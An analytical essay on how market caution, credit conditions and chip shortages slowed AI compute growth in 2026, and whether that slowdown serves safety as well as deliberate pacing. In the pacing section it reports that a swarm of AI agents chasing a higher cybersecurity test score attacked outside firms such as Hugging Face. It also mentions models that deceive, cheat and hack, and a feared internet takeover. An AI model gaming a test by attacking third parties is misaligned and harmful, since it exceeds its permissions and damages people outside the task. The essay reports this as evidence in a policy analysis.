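Almost all of this is time for building, delivery and permits, and it would remain even if investors were not cautious. Caution slows the buildout by leading investors to scale in steps. A company that wants a thousand times as much computing is unlikely to order it all at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. It will more likely grow tenfold, release a product, look at the revenue and then decide whether to grow tenfold again. Epoch AI gives the example of Sam Altman, who tried to skip these steps in early 2024 by seeking $7 trillion and met with disbelief from investors and chipmakers.

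Lead times slow growth mainly in combination with this habit. Suppose three expansions take two, three and four years to build. An investor who waits for each one to open before ordering the next finishes after nine years. An investor who orders one a year finishes after six, and one who orders all three at once finishes after four. Waiting to see results therefore accounts for five of the nine years. Adding a year for each tenfold increase would give a delay of less than two years, but Epoch AI's delay is as long as five because each round has to wait for the last and the waits get longer.

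Epoch AI was confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. It puts the added time for each tenfold increase in scale at about a year in one place and eight months in another, and thinks it could be as little as four months. The midpoints in its table imply slightly more than a year. Developers could shorten the process by applying for permits before they have funding, and investors might not need to wait for a product launch if better tests could predict what a model would earn.

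### What the compute stock has done since

The leading developers have not slowed as the estimate predicted. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. Both rates are well above the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI had expected to decline.

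Individual sites have also grown quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the most powerful AI data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026, a rate of more than threefold a year. Developers and their landlords mostly started larger sites without waiting to see whether earlier ones succeeded, so they behaved more like the investor in the example who orders every year.

Growth in the world's total computing capacity has slowed only a little. New capacity, measured by the chips sold each quarter, grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2023 figure was a one-off, when ChatGPT's success coincided with the launch of the H100, so the drop from six to 2.5 is little evidence of caution. An earlier Epoch AI fit to all sales since 2022 gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1.

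The total stock is a better guide. It tripled in 2025 and then grew about 2.6-fold in the most recent year. A year of the slower growth leaves the stock about 13% smaller than another tripling would have, or a month and a half behind. Even that gap may be partly due to timing, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July and some customers may have been waiting for them. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown in new capacity, but they were not statistically significant.

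Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% range that spans about a factor of two, so a change from 3 to 2.6 is within the margin of error. The estimates also include chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. The total therefore includes Amazon's idle servers, and a power shortage could slow the growth of usable computing without affecting the estimates.

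A more visible slowdown is likely in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more AI computing each year. If capex grew by 70%, as in recent years, new capacity would grow about 2.2-fold, close to the measured rate. But if the four largest hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, their capex will grow by only about 37%. If other buyers followed the same path, new capacity would grow about 1.8-fold, and the world's compute stock would roughly double in 2027 instead of growing 2.6-fold. This forecast assumes no budget cuts or refused loans.

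### How one party's doubt reaches the others

The parties to the buildout check on each other, so a doubt about one gives all the others a reason to hesitate. TSMC looks at its customers' finances, buildings and electricity before it adds capacity. Lenders look at the tenant and the date when power will arrive. The tenant may be able to leave if that date slips, and the utility wants collateral that the developer may have to borrow.

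Suppose a site needs a utility, a bank, a tenant and a chip supplier, and each commits only if it sees at least an 80% chance that the other three will deliver. If everyone thinks each party is 95% reliable, the chance that any three deliver is about 86%, and the site goes ahead. If the utility then runs late on another project and the others come to think it is only 85% reliable, the chance that it and two others all deliver drops to 77%, so the bank, the tenant and the chip supplier all stop. The utility is still ready to proceed, but it has nobody to build for. A modest loss of confidence in one party has halted the project, although the other three are as reliable as before.

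Parts of this chain reaction have already happened. Oracle sent its force majeure notice because of power problems in New Mexico, and lenders then examined their loan terms more closely. Higher memory prices led server makers to raise their own prices, which led operators to drop projects. On TSMC's October call, an analyst asked how the company would avoid overbuilding if power, funding, memory or packaging failed to keep pace with its chips. TSMC still had more demand than it could meet, as 박 reported, so the doubts of lenders and shareholders had not yet affected the chip factories. However, the chips in Amazon's warehouses are a warning sign, because TSMC's inspectors are looking for such stockpiles.

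Optimism spreads in the same way. SemiAnalysis noticed that neoclouds rushed to buy hardware when rents rose, which made chips scarcer and pushed rents up further. If confidence fell, those extra orders would disappear along with orders from customers who had lost their funding, so chip orders would fall much more sharply than the use of AI.

For now, the queue for TSMC's chips protects the buildout from a drop in demand. If demand for advanced chips is 30% to 50% above supply, as an analyst suggested in July, between 23% and 33% of it could disappear without idling any production lines. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its neocloud forecast by about $129 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what hyperscalers and neoclouds together might spend on AI capex in 2027. On these figures, even a severe credit squeeze on neoclouds would mostly change who gets the chips. If many of the queued orders are duplicates,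 though, a smaller drop in demand could leave production lines idle.

### How much of the slowdown is caution?

TSMC's caution probably explains about a third of the 2026 chip shortage, which would set the world's compute stock back by roughly one month. This estimate compares the same analyst's figure for the shortage with the extra capacity TSMC could have had.

Chips sold in the past year make up about 60% of the world's compute stock, because the stock grew 2.6-fold over that year. If factories had met all the demand in 2026, they would have made 30% to 50% more chips, and the stock at the end of the year would have been about 18% to 31% larger. At the current rate of growth, the shortfall amounts to a delay of two to three and a half months. If TSMC had spent as much in each of 2023 and 2024 as it did in 2025, it would have had roughly 13% more capacity, enough to make the stock 8% larger.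 That accounts for about one month of the delay, or 30% to 45% of it. The rest is mostly due to the time it takes to build factories and the fact that nobody foresaw the demand.

Caution elsewhere in the chain added little delay in 2026. Other companies took over some of the sites that Microsoft gave up. The idle servers in Amazon's warehouses amount to about three days of growth in the world's computing capacity. They are idle because they lack power, which is only partly a result of caution. The loans that banks refused in the autumn would have paid for sites opening in 2027 or 2028.

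The true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. It would be close to zero if a shortage of memory or packaging had left TSMC's extra processors unfinished, as it might well have in 2025. But memory makers had held back too, so caution also caused part of that shortage. The share would be above half if TSMC had spent all the extra money on the 3-nanometre lines that AI chips need most, or if many of the orders behind the analyst's figure are duplicates and the real shortage is smaller. The share will probably be higher in 2027 and 2028, because lenders have become warier and the hyperscalers have little cash flow left to spend.

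## How far does a slower buildout slow frontier training?

A one-month delay in the compute stock doesn't have to delay new AI models by a month. A frontier developer divides its chips among serving customers, running experiments and training the models it will release. If the stock grows more slowly, the developer can keep training compute (the number of operations used to train one model) growing at the old pace by moving chips to training from customers and experiments.

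### Giving training a larger share

If growth in a developer's compute stock slows from 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold a year, the stock grows 4.8-fold over two years instead of 10.9-fold. If the developer also triples the share that goes to its largest training run over those two years, that run still becomes 14.5 times bigger, so an outsider who looked only at the size of the largest models would not see the slowdown.

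If the largest run's share of computing rises from 10% to 30%, the computing left for customers and experiments grows only 3.8-fold in those two years, compared with 10.9-fold without the slowdown or the change in shares.

Epoch AI thought in 2025 that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave their largest runs a growing share of their computing stock. If the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, that share would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. A developer that starts at 10% would need its entire stock for one run in less than three years, and one that starts at 30% would reach that point in about 18 months. The limit comes sooner in practice, because a company that stopped serving customers would have little revenue. If no run can take more than half of the stock, the first developer has about two years and the second about seven months. After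 that, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock, so a slower buildout slows training by the same amount.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between training and experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a developer's research computing and experiments take the rest. If that is roughly right, developers in 2025 could have moved a good deal of computing from experiments to training.

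Developers can also train for longer on the same chips. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. After about nine months, though, a developer is better off restarting with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

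### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues also made the most explicit estimate of how much a compute slowdown would slow AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research computing grew at nearly the same rate.

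Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is an algorithmic multiplier. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, so a method that needs only a third of the operations triples A. The second equation describes how fast A grows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that goes into experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Once growth is steady, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of research computing, the time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

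On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold growth a year cuts the growth rate by about a third. The doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about ten and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the second equation because compute is plausibly the bottleneck and because doing so simplifies the mathematics. They acknowledged that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without extra chips.

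They tested the first equation on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so comparing sizes within a family isolates the effect of compute. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the 30 results fell close to straight lines with similar slopes across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for Meta's use of the same training text for every Llama size. At that slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

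Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the evidence decisive, because it covered only two families and the results levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The evidence also bears only on the first equation. Comparing models that share the same methods can't show where better methods come from, and the forecast depends heavily on where they come from.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon, with success half the time, in 2033 instead of 2029 on the old trend. If they had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

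If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. But compute matters slightly less if human researchers also contribute to new methods. In that case, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Horizons sped up instead

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At that pace, models would reach one working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, roughly two years earlier than the old trend implied and six years earlier than the slowdown forecast.

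Compute has grown too slowly to explain this under the model, in which horizons growing tenfold a year would need compute to grow by about as much. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly tripled in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Allowing for cheaper computing, compute grew about fourfold a year at OpenAI and fivefold at Anthropic. Either the model was wrong about where progress comes from, or something changed after 2025.

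Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

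A stage of training that starts with very little compute can grow much faster than the compute stock, but only for a while. The essay *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. As of METR's November figures, progress had not yet slowed.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that each developer has had only one such speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so large-scale reinforcement learning may account for both.

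OpenAI's pretraining has sped up too, which weakens this explanation. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen material and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better methods could be responsible, but so could chips. Abilene opened in September 2025, five months before the acceleration, and its computing power roughly quadrupled by May.

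The speed-up may also be narrower than METR's measure suggests, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### Training runs are smaller than outsiders thought

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that many took far fewer, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported.

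That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the thread pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

By rough arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 operations would take a small share of Anthropic's spending on computing. If an Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that, as Epoch AI assumes in an illustration, the run would need about 93 million chip-hours. At the October rent of $2.74 per chip-hour, that would cost about $250 million, or 2.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. A site with Abilene's capacity in May could finish the run in about eight days. Real runs are often less efficient, and Anthropic trains several models a year, but a run that needed four times as many chip-hours would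 still take only a tenth of one quarter's spending.

A slower buildout would therefore have done little to stop Anthropic from training most of its 2026 models, but it could have delayed them by leaving less computing for the research that made such small runs possible.

Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Many estimates of algorithmic progress depend on such figures. They subtract the growth in training compute from the growth in capability and attribute the rest to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues used this approach to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from roughly 2 to 37. If outsiders overestimated compute mainly for recent models, methods have improved faster than that.

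### Can better methods replace chips?

The best evidence that AI can speed up capability gains is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

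If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if compute grows as before, methods have to improve two and a half to three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup came from AI.

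New methods need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter equally and can partly replace each other. If so, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so the necessary increase may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

Under the same formula, a developer with half as much compute for experiments would find new methods about 29% more slowly, and twice as much labour would make up the difference. When agents are multiplying labour this quickly, they might overcome a moderate shortage of chips.

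Claude has also become good at saving compute directly. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without changing its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

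Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while its smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group, put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated it. The delay was modeled, not observed, but the estimate is consistent with Anthropic's training runs using a small part of its chips.

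### Do better methods need chips to find them?

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a developer may use most of its chips to search for algorithms that need fewer chips.

Researchers have to test their ideas, and many ideas fail. An AI agent that writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes still has to wait for the experiment to run. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that, at an earlier stage of automation, AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and methods are only one source of progress.

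Cheap experiments can also mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If small experiments often fail this way, researchers have to repeat the promising ones at a scale where chips are expensive.

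Some methods are worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with invented numbers, in which a design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that discovers the design and then enlarges its runs will attribute the whole gain to its algorithms, although the bigger runs produced much of it.

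Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart. In another invented example, a year of new methods gave a measured gain of about 3.3-fold, which fell to 2.5-fold when training compute was held fixed. A reduction of that size would matter over several years of slow growth in compute, but it would not stop progress in methods.

AI systems that do research use computing too. In one week of July 2026, research carried out by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. If Anthropic's 12% share grew at that rate, it would reach nearly all of the company's research computing after three doublings. Such growth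 can't last long without far more chips or agents that need far less computing.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better hardware and software accounted for the difference. A slower buildout would directly slow the growth in raw computing capacity, and so reduce the number of agents doing research.

The two positions differ mainly on whether extra labour can make up for running fewer experiments. If it can, as in Cotra's formula, a moderate shortage of chips will barely slow a developer with enough capable agents. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and chips, extra agents will soon sit idle. METR's report supports the first view, at least up to the present level of automation.

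Anthropic's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since it ran short of computing in early 2026 and still progressed about twice as fast as before. But its spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, so it never had to do research with a stock of computing whose growth had really slowed. Nobody has yet observed a frontier developer in that position.

### How long a delay?

A formula that Whitfill and colleagues give in an appendix makes it possible to put rough numbers on the disagreement. With their values for OpenAI, the growth rate of capability is proportional to

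g(training) + 0.95 × [0.33 × g(experiments) + 0.67 × g(labour)]

where each g is a logarithmic growth rate. Labour in their version means human staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. It could also include AI agents, which makes a large difference to the result.

In the slowdown described at the start, computing grows 2.2-fold a year for two years instead of 3.3-fold, which leaves the compute stock about a year behind. The table shows how long a developer would then need to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 24 months. The tenfold growth in labour is a guess, a little below the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report for themselves.

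| Assumption about research | Months needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 36 | 12 months |
| Human researchers matter too | 34 | 10 months |
| Agents raise labour tenfold a year, but fewer chips mean fewer agents | 32 | 8 months |
| The same, and the developer keeps its largest training runs growing 3.3-fold | 28 | 4 months |
| Labour grows tenfold however many chips there are, and the largest runs keep growing | 25 | 1 month |

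METR's November figures contradict the model in the first row, at least as a description of 2026. The last row assumes that agents need no extra chips, which can't be right for long. The third and fourth rows are more plausible, and they suggest that a compute stock one year behind would delay frontier capabilities by about four to eight months. The full range is one month to a year.

The formula assumes steady growth and a fixed trade-off between labour and experiments. If extra labour runs out of useful experiments, the delay moves towards the top of the range. A longer slowdown would also make the delay a larger part of the lost time, because a developer can't keep raising the share of its computing that goes to its largest run for much more than two years.

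Under companies' announced spending plans, the world's compute stock may double in 2027 instead of growing 2.6-fold again. That would leave it about four and a half months behind by the end of the year. In the same proportions, frontier capabilities would arrive between two weeks and four and a half months late, most likely one and a half to three months. Caution delayed the compute stock by about a month in 2026, which would delay frontier capabilities by about ten to twenty days.

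## Does a market slowdown serve safety as well as a chosen one?

Suppliers' caution probably delayed frontier capabilities by ten to twenty days in 2026, but nobody had planned to use those days. Some of the people who build frontier models want a much longer delay through what they call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### What pacing is for

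In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, since about that summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of better ones, and he feared that this progress could outrun developers' ability to understand and control the systems. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

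In 2023 Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. If a slowdown provided "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), he thought the risk would fall greatly.

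Two months earlier, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter on the subject, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. In an early count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

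In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

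Others think a year or two is far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that this would require an agreement with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

A delay of a given length is most useful shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls this period a critical window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens may not lengthen it.

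### What the market can do without an agreement

A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to the others, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described as a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement among the developers could solve this, but agreeing to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need the government's support. Even the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws could only urge the companies to cooperate. They wrote in a September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

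Lenders raised their prices in the autumn of 2026 without needing an agreement. Each looked at its own loans, and the market for data centre junk bonds closed within weeks. This pullback did not need approval from antitrust lawyers or verification by governments.

A market slowdown can also affect companies that would never sign a pledge. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs come largely from the same TSMC factories, so the chip shortage of 2026 affected every American frontier developer, while Anthropic's pretraining delay slowed only Anthropic. The shortage affected developers unevenly, though, because companies that had ordered early or could pay more got more chips.

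A market slowdown would slow China less, since state money can replace cautious lenders. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warned that a crash could speed up China's rise. Its argument rested partly on the idea that language models had plateaued, which events in 2026 disproved, but a crash with another cause could have the same effect.

At its present size, the slowdown helps China very little. The AI Futures Project estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A delay of ten to twenty days is about 4% of that time. The United States also has about nine times as much AI computing as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), and the speed of AI research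 increasingly depends on computing.

### Lenders look at profit

A market slowdown may not restrain dangerous models, because lenders and suppliers watch for losses and a dangerous model may be very profitable. For example, an AI system that can find flaws in any company's software is useful to criminals but also worth a great deal to the companies that need to fix those flaws.

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of whether lenders respond to safety incidents. Sam Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. Lenders became stricter in August, soon after the attack, but the reasons financiers gave reporters that autumn did not include misbehaving agents.

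METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress did not deter investors either. That acceleration was Amodei's first reason for slowing down, yet in November investors gave the company about $79 billion to continue.

Danger does affect investors when they expect it to lead to regulation. Calls to slow AI development were among the worries behind October's fall in Asian chip shares. But this signal is weak and indirect, and a developer could avoid it by hiding its incidents.

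#### Who slows down first

Lenders cut off the borrowers least likely to repay, regardless of their safety practices, so the squeeze of 2026 hurt neoclouds and barely touched hyperscalers. If the squeeze got worse, Google could keep building from its own profits, while Anthropic, which rents most of its computing, would have to rely on partners and shareholders. Anthropic is also the company that chose to delay a model, so a market slowdown could give the lead to a competitor that had not chosen to delay.

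A smaller group of frontier developers might find it easier to agree on pacing, because each would have fewer rivals to watch. But a developer that survived only as part of a much larger company might have less freedom to delay a product. Neither effect appeared in 2026, when the squeeze was too short to force any frontier developer out.

#### What happens to safety work

A shortage of computing slows both capabilities research and safety research. If both take 10% longer, developers are no better prepared when a dangerous model arrives. Work that needs few chips, such as passing laws or improving physical security, still benefits from the extra time.

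A developer short of chips or money will probably protect its paying customers and its next model before safety research, which brings in little revenue. The share for safety is already small. Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6% of its AI research compute in July. Outside safety researchers could also lose funding in a crash, because many of their donors hold technology shares.

So far there is little sign that the shortage of computing has hurt safety budgets. Anthropic was short of computing early in the year and still moved more than 100 people towards safety work in the autumn, but by then it had plenty of investors' money. A year of falling revenue would be a harder test of those budgets.

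The 2026 pacing proposals reserve chips for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities, 19% for customers and 4% for other research, including safety. A moderate reallocation cuts the capabilities share to 20% and raises the customer share to 51% and the other research share to 11%. If a chip shortage alone cut capabilities computing that far, and the company still divided its chips in the original proportions, it would have to lose 70% of them. Customers and safety researchers would also lose 70% of their computing.

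Felipecalerof similarly objects that a ban on new data centres would hit ordinary uses of AI as hard as frontier research. Society would lose the benefits of those uses and a chance to get used to AI while it is still fairly weak.

#### Methods are harder to see than buildings

A developer with fewer chips has more reason to look for methods that need less computing. Outsiders can't count those methods the way they can count data centres in satellite images. They already tend to overestimate the computing behind Claude models.

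Better methods may arrive whether or not chips are scarce, so the shortage is probably a minor cause of them. But any efficiency gains it did cause would make training compute a less reliable warning sign, and many proposed rules depend on that measure. A developer that learned to match this year's best model with a fifth of the computing could stay below a legal threshold it would have crossed a year earlier.

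#### When confidence returns

Credit conditions can change much faster than safety research advances. The junk bond market for data centres reopened in December, and Microsoft's retreat of 2025 ended within months. Neither reversal required progress on safety first.

After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised this problem with temporary slowdowns in general. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to build real safeguards. A credit squeeze is even less predictable than a company's own decision to slow down.

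A market slowdown may also take effect at the wrong time, because a loan refused in the autumn of 2026 delays a site that would have opened in 2027 or 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. If the forecast is right, some of the delayed sites would have opened during the most valuable months for safety work, but the rest would have opened later.

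### A compute overhang in numbers

A slowdown can also lead to faster progress later. Computing capacity that frontier training doesn't use can build up, creating a compute overhang, and progress can jump when developers put that capacity to use. Unused methods can build up in the same way.

Suppose that every year the computing available for a developer's largest training run triples, and better methods triple what each operation achieves. Together, these gains improve the strongest model the developer can train ninefold a year, or threefold in six months. The table compares three cases over those six months.

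| Case | Chips | Methods | Strongest model after six months (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1.73 times | 1.73 times | 3 |
| Nobody trains new frontier models, but building and research continue | 1.73 times | 1.73 times | 1, then 3 once training resumes |
| Building grows half as fast | 1.32 times | 1.73 times | 2.3 |

In the second case, no stronger model existed for six months, but the pause ended with a threefold jump instead of a gradual climb. The developer is then where it would have been without the pause, apart from the months it takes to train the model. If the pause came before the critical window, safety researchers gained nothing inside the window, and they have less time to study the intermediate models.

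The pause may do better than that if research progress depends on new models. If methods improved only 1.4-fold in the six months, the developer would be about five weeks behind when it resumed.

In the third case, a market slowdown leaves no stock of unused chips, because nobody made them. The developer keeps training and is about six weeks behind after six months. It stays behind unless the buildout later goes faster than it did before the slowdown. For the developer to catch up within a year, the number of chips would have to grow almost fourfold instead of threefold, and factories that are already full can't do that quickly. In this example, a chip shortage delays the developer less than the pause does at first, but the delay lasts longer.

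#### When customers cause the slowdown

The result is different if customers stop spending and chips stand idle. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argued that a crash would mostly hurt cloud companies, and that AI developers might neither gain nor lose much because computing would become cheap. In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, weaker demand leaves a developer with more computing for research. Any developer that still had cash could also rent other companies' idle chips.

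That kind of slowdown could speed up frontier research just as the public concluded that the boom was over. No such slowdown had happened by December 2026, when rents for AI chips were still high.

#### Is the overhang a serious problem?

Several writers think developers and regulators can keep overhangs small. Felipecalerof recommends a limit on computing that rises slowly throughout the critical window, because steady progress uses up some of the new chips and methods as they arrive. But Felipecalerof also warns that a long slowdown makes the limit harder to enforce, since more companies and countries can afford to break it each year.

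The AI Futures Project proposes that American developers use the freed computing to serve customers. The chips would earn money instead of sitting idle, although a company could still switch them back to research. The group worries more about international agreements that last for years, because a large stock of computing might lead to very fast progress if an agreement collapsed.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids part of the problem by changing what has to wait. Developers could train continuously, but could not use a new model for ordinary internal work until they had tested it for a fixed number of days. Delaying the training itself, the post argues, would store up better methods.

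Recent training runs are another reason to think that extra chips matter less than they once did. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed only a small share of its computing, so developers already own far more chips than they use for one training run. A pause of a few months would add little to that surplus. A more realistic concern is that better methods would accumulate during a pause.

### Six weeks that became two or three days

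Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This may seem surprising, since Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

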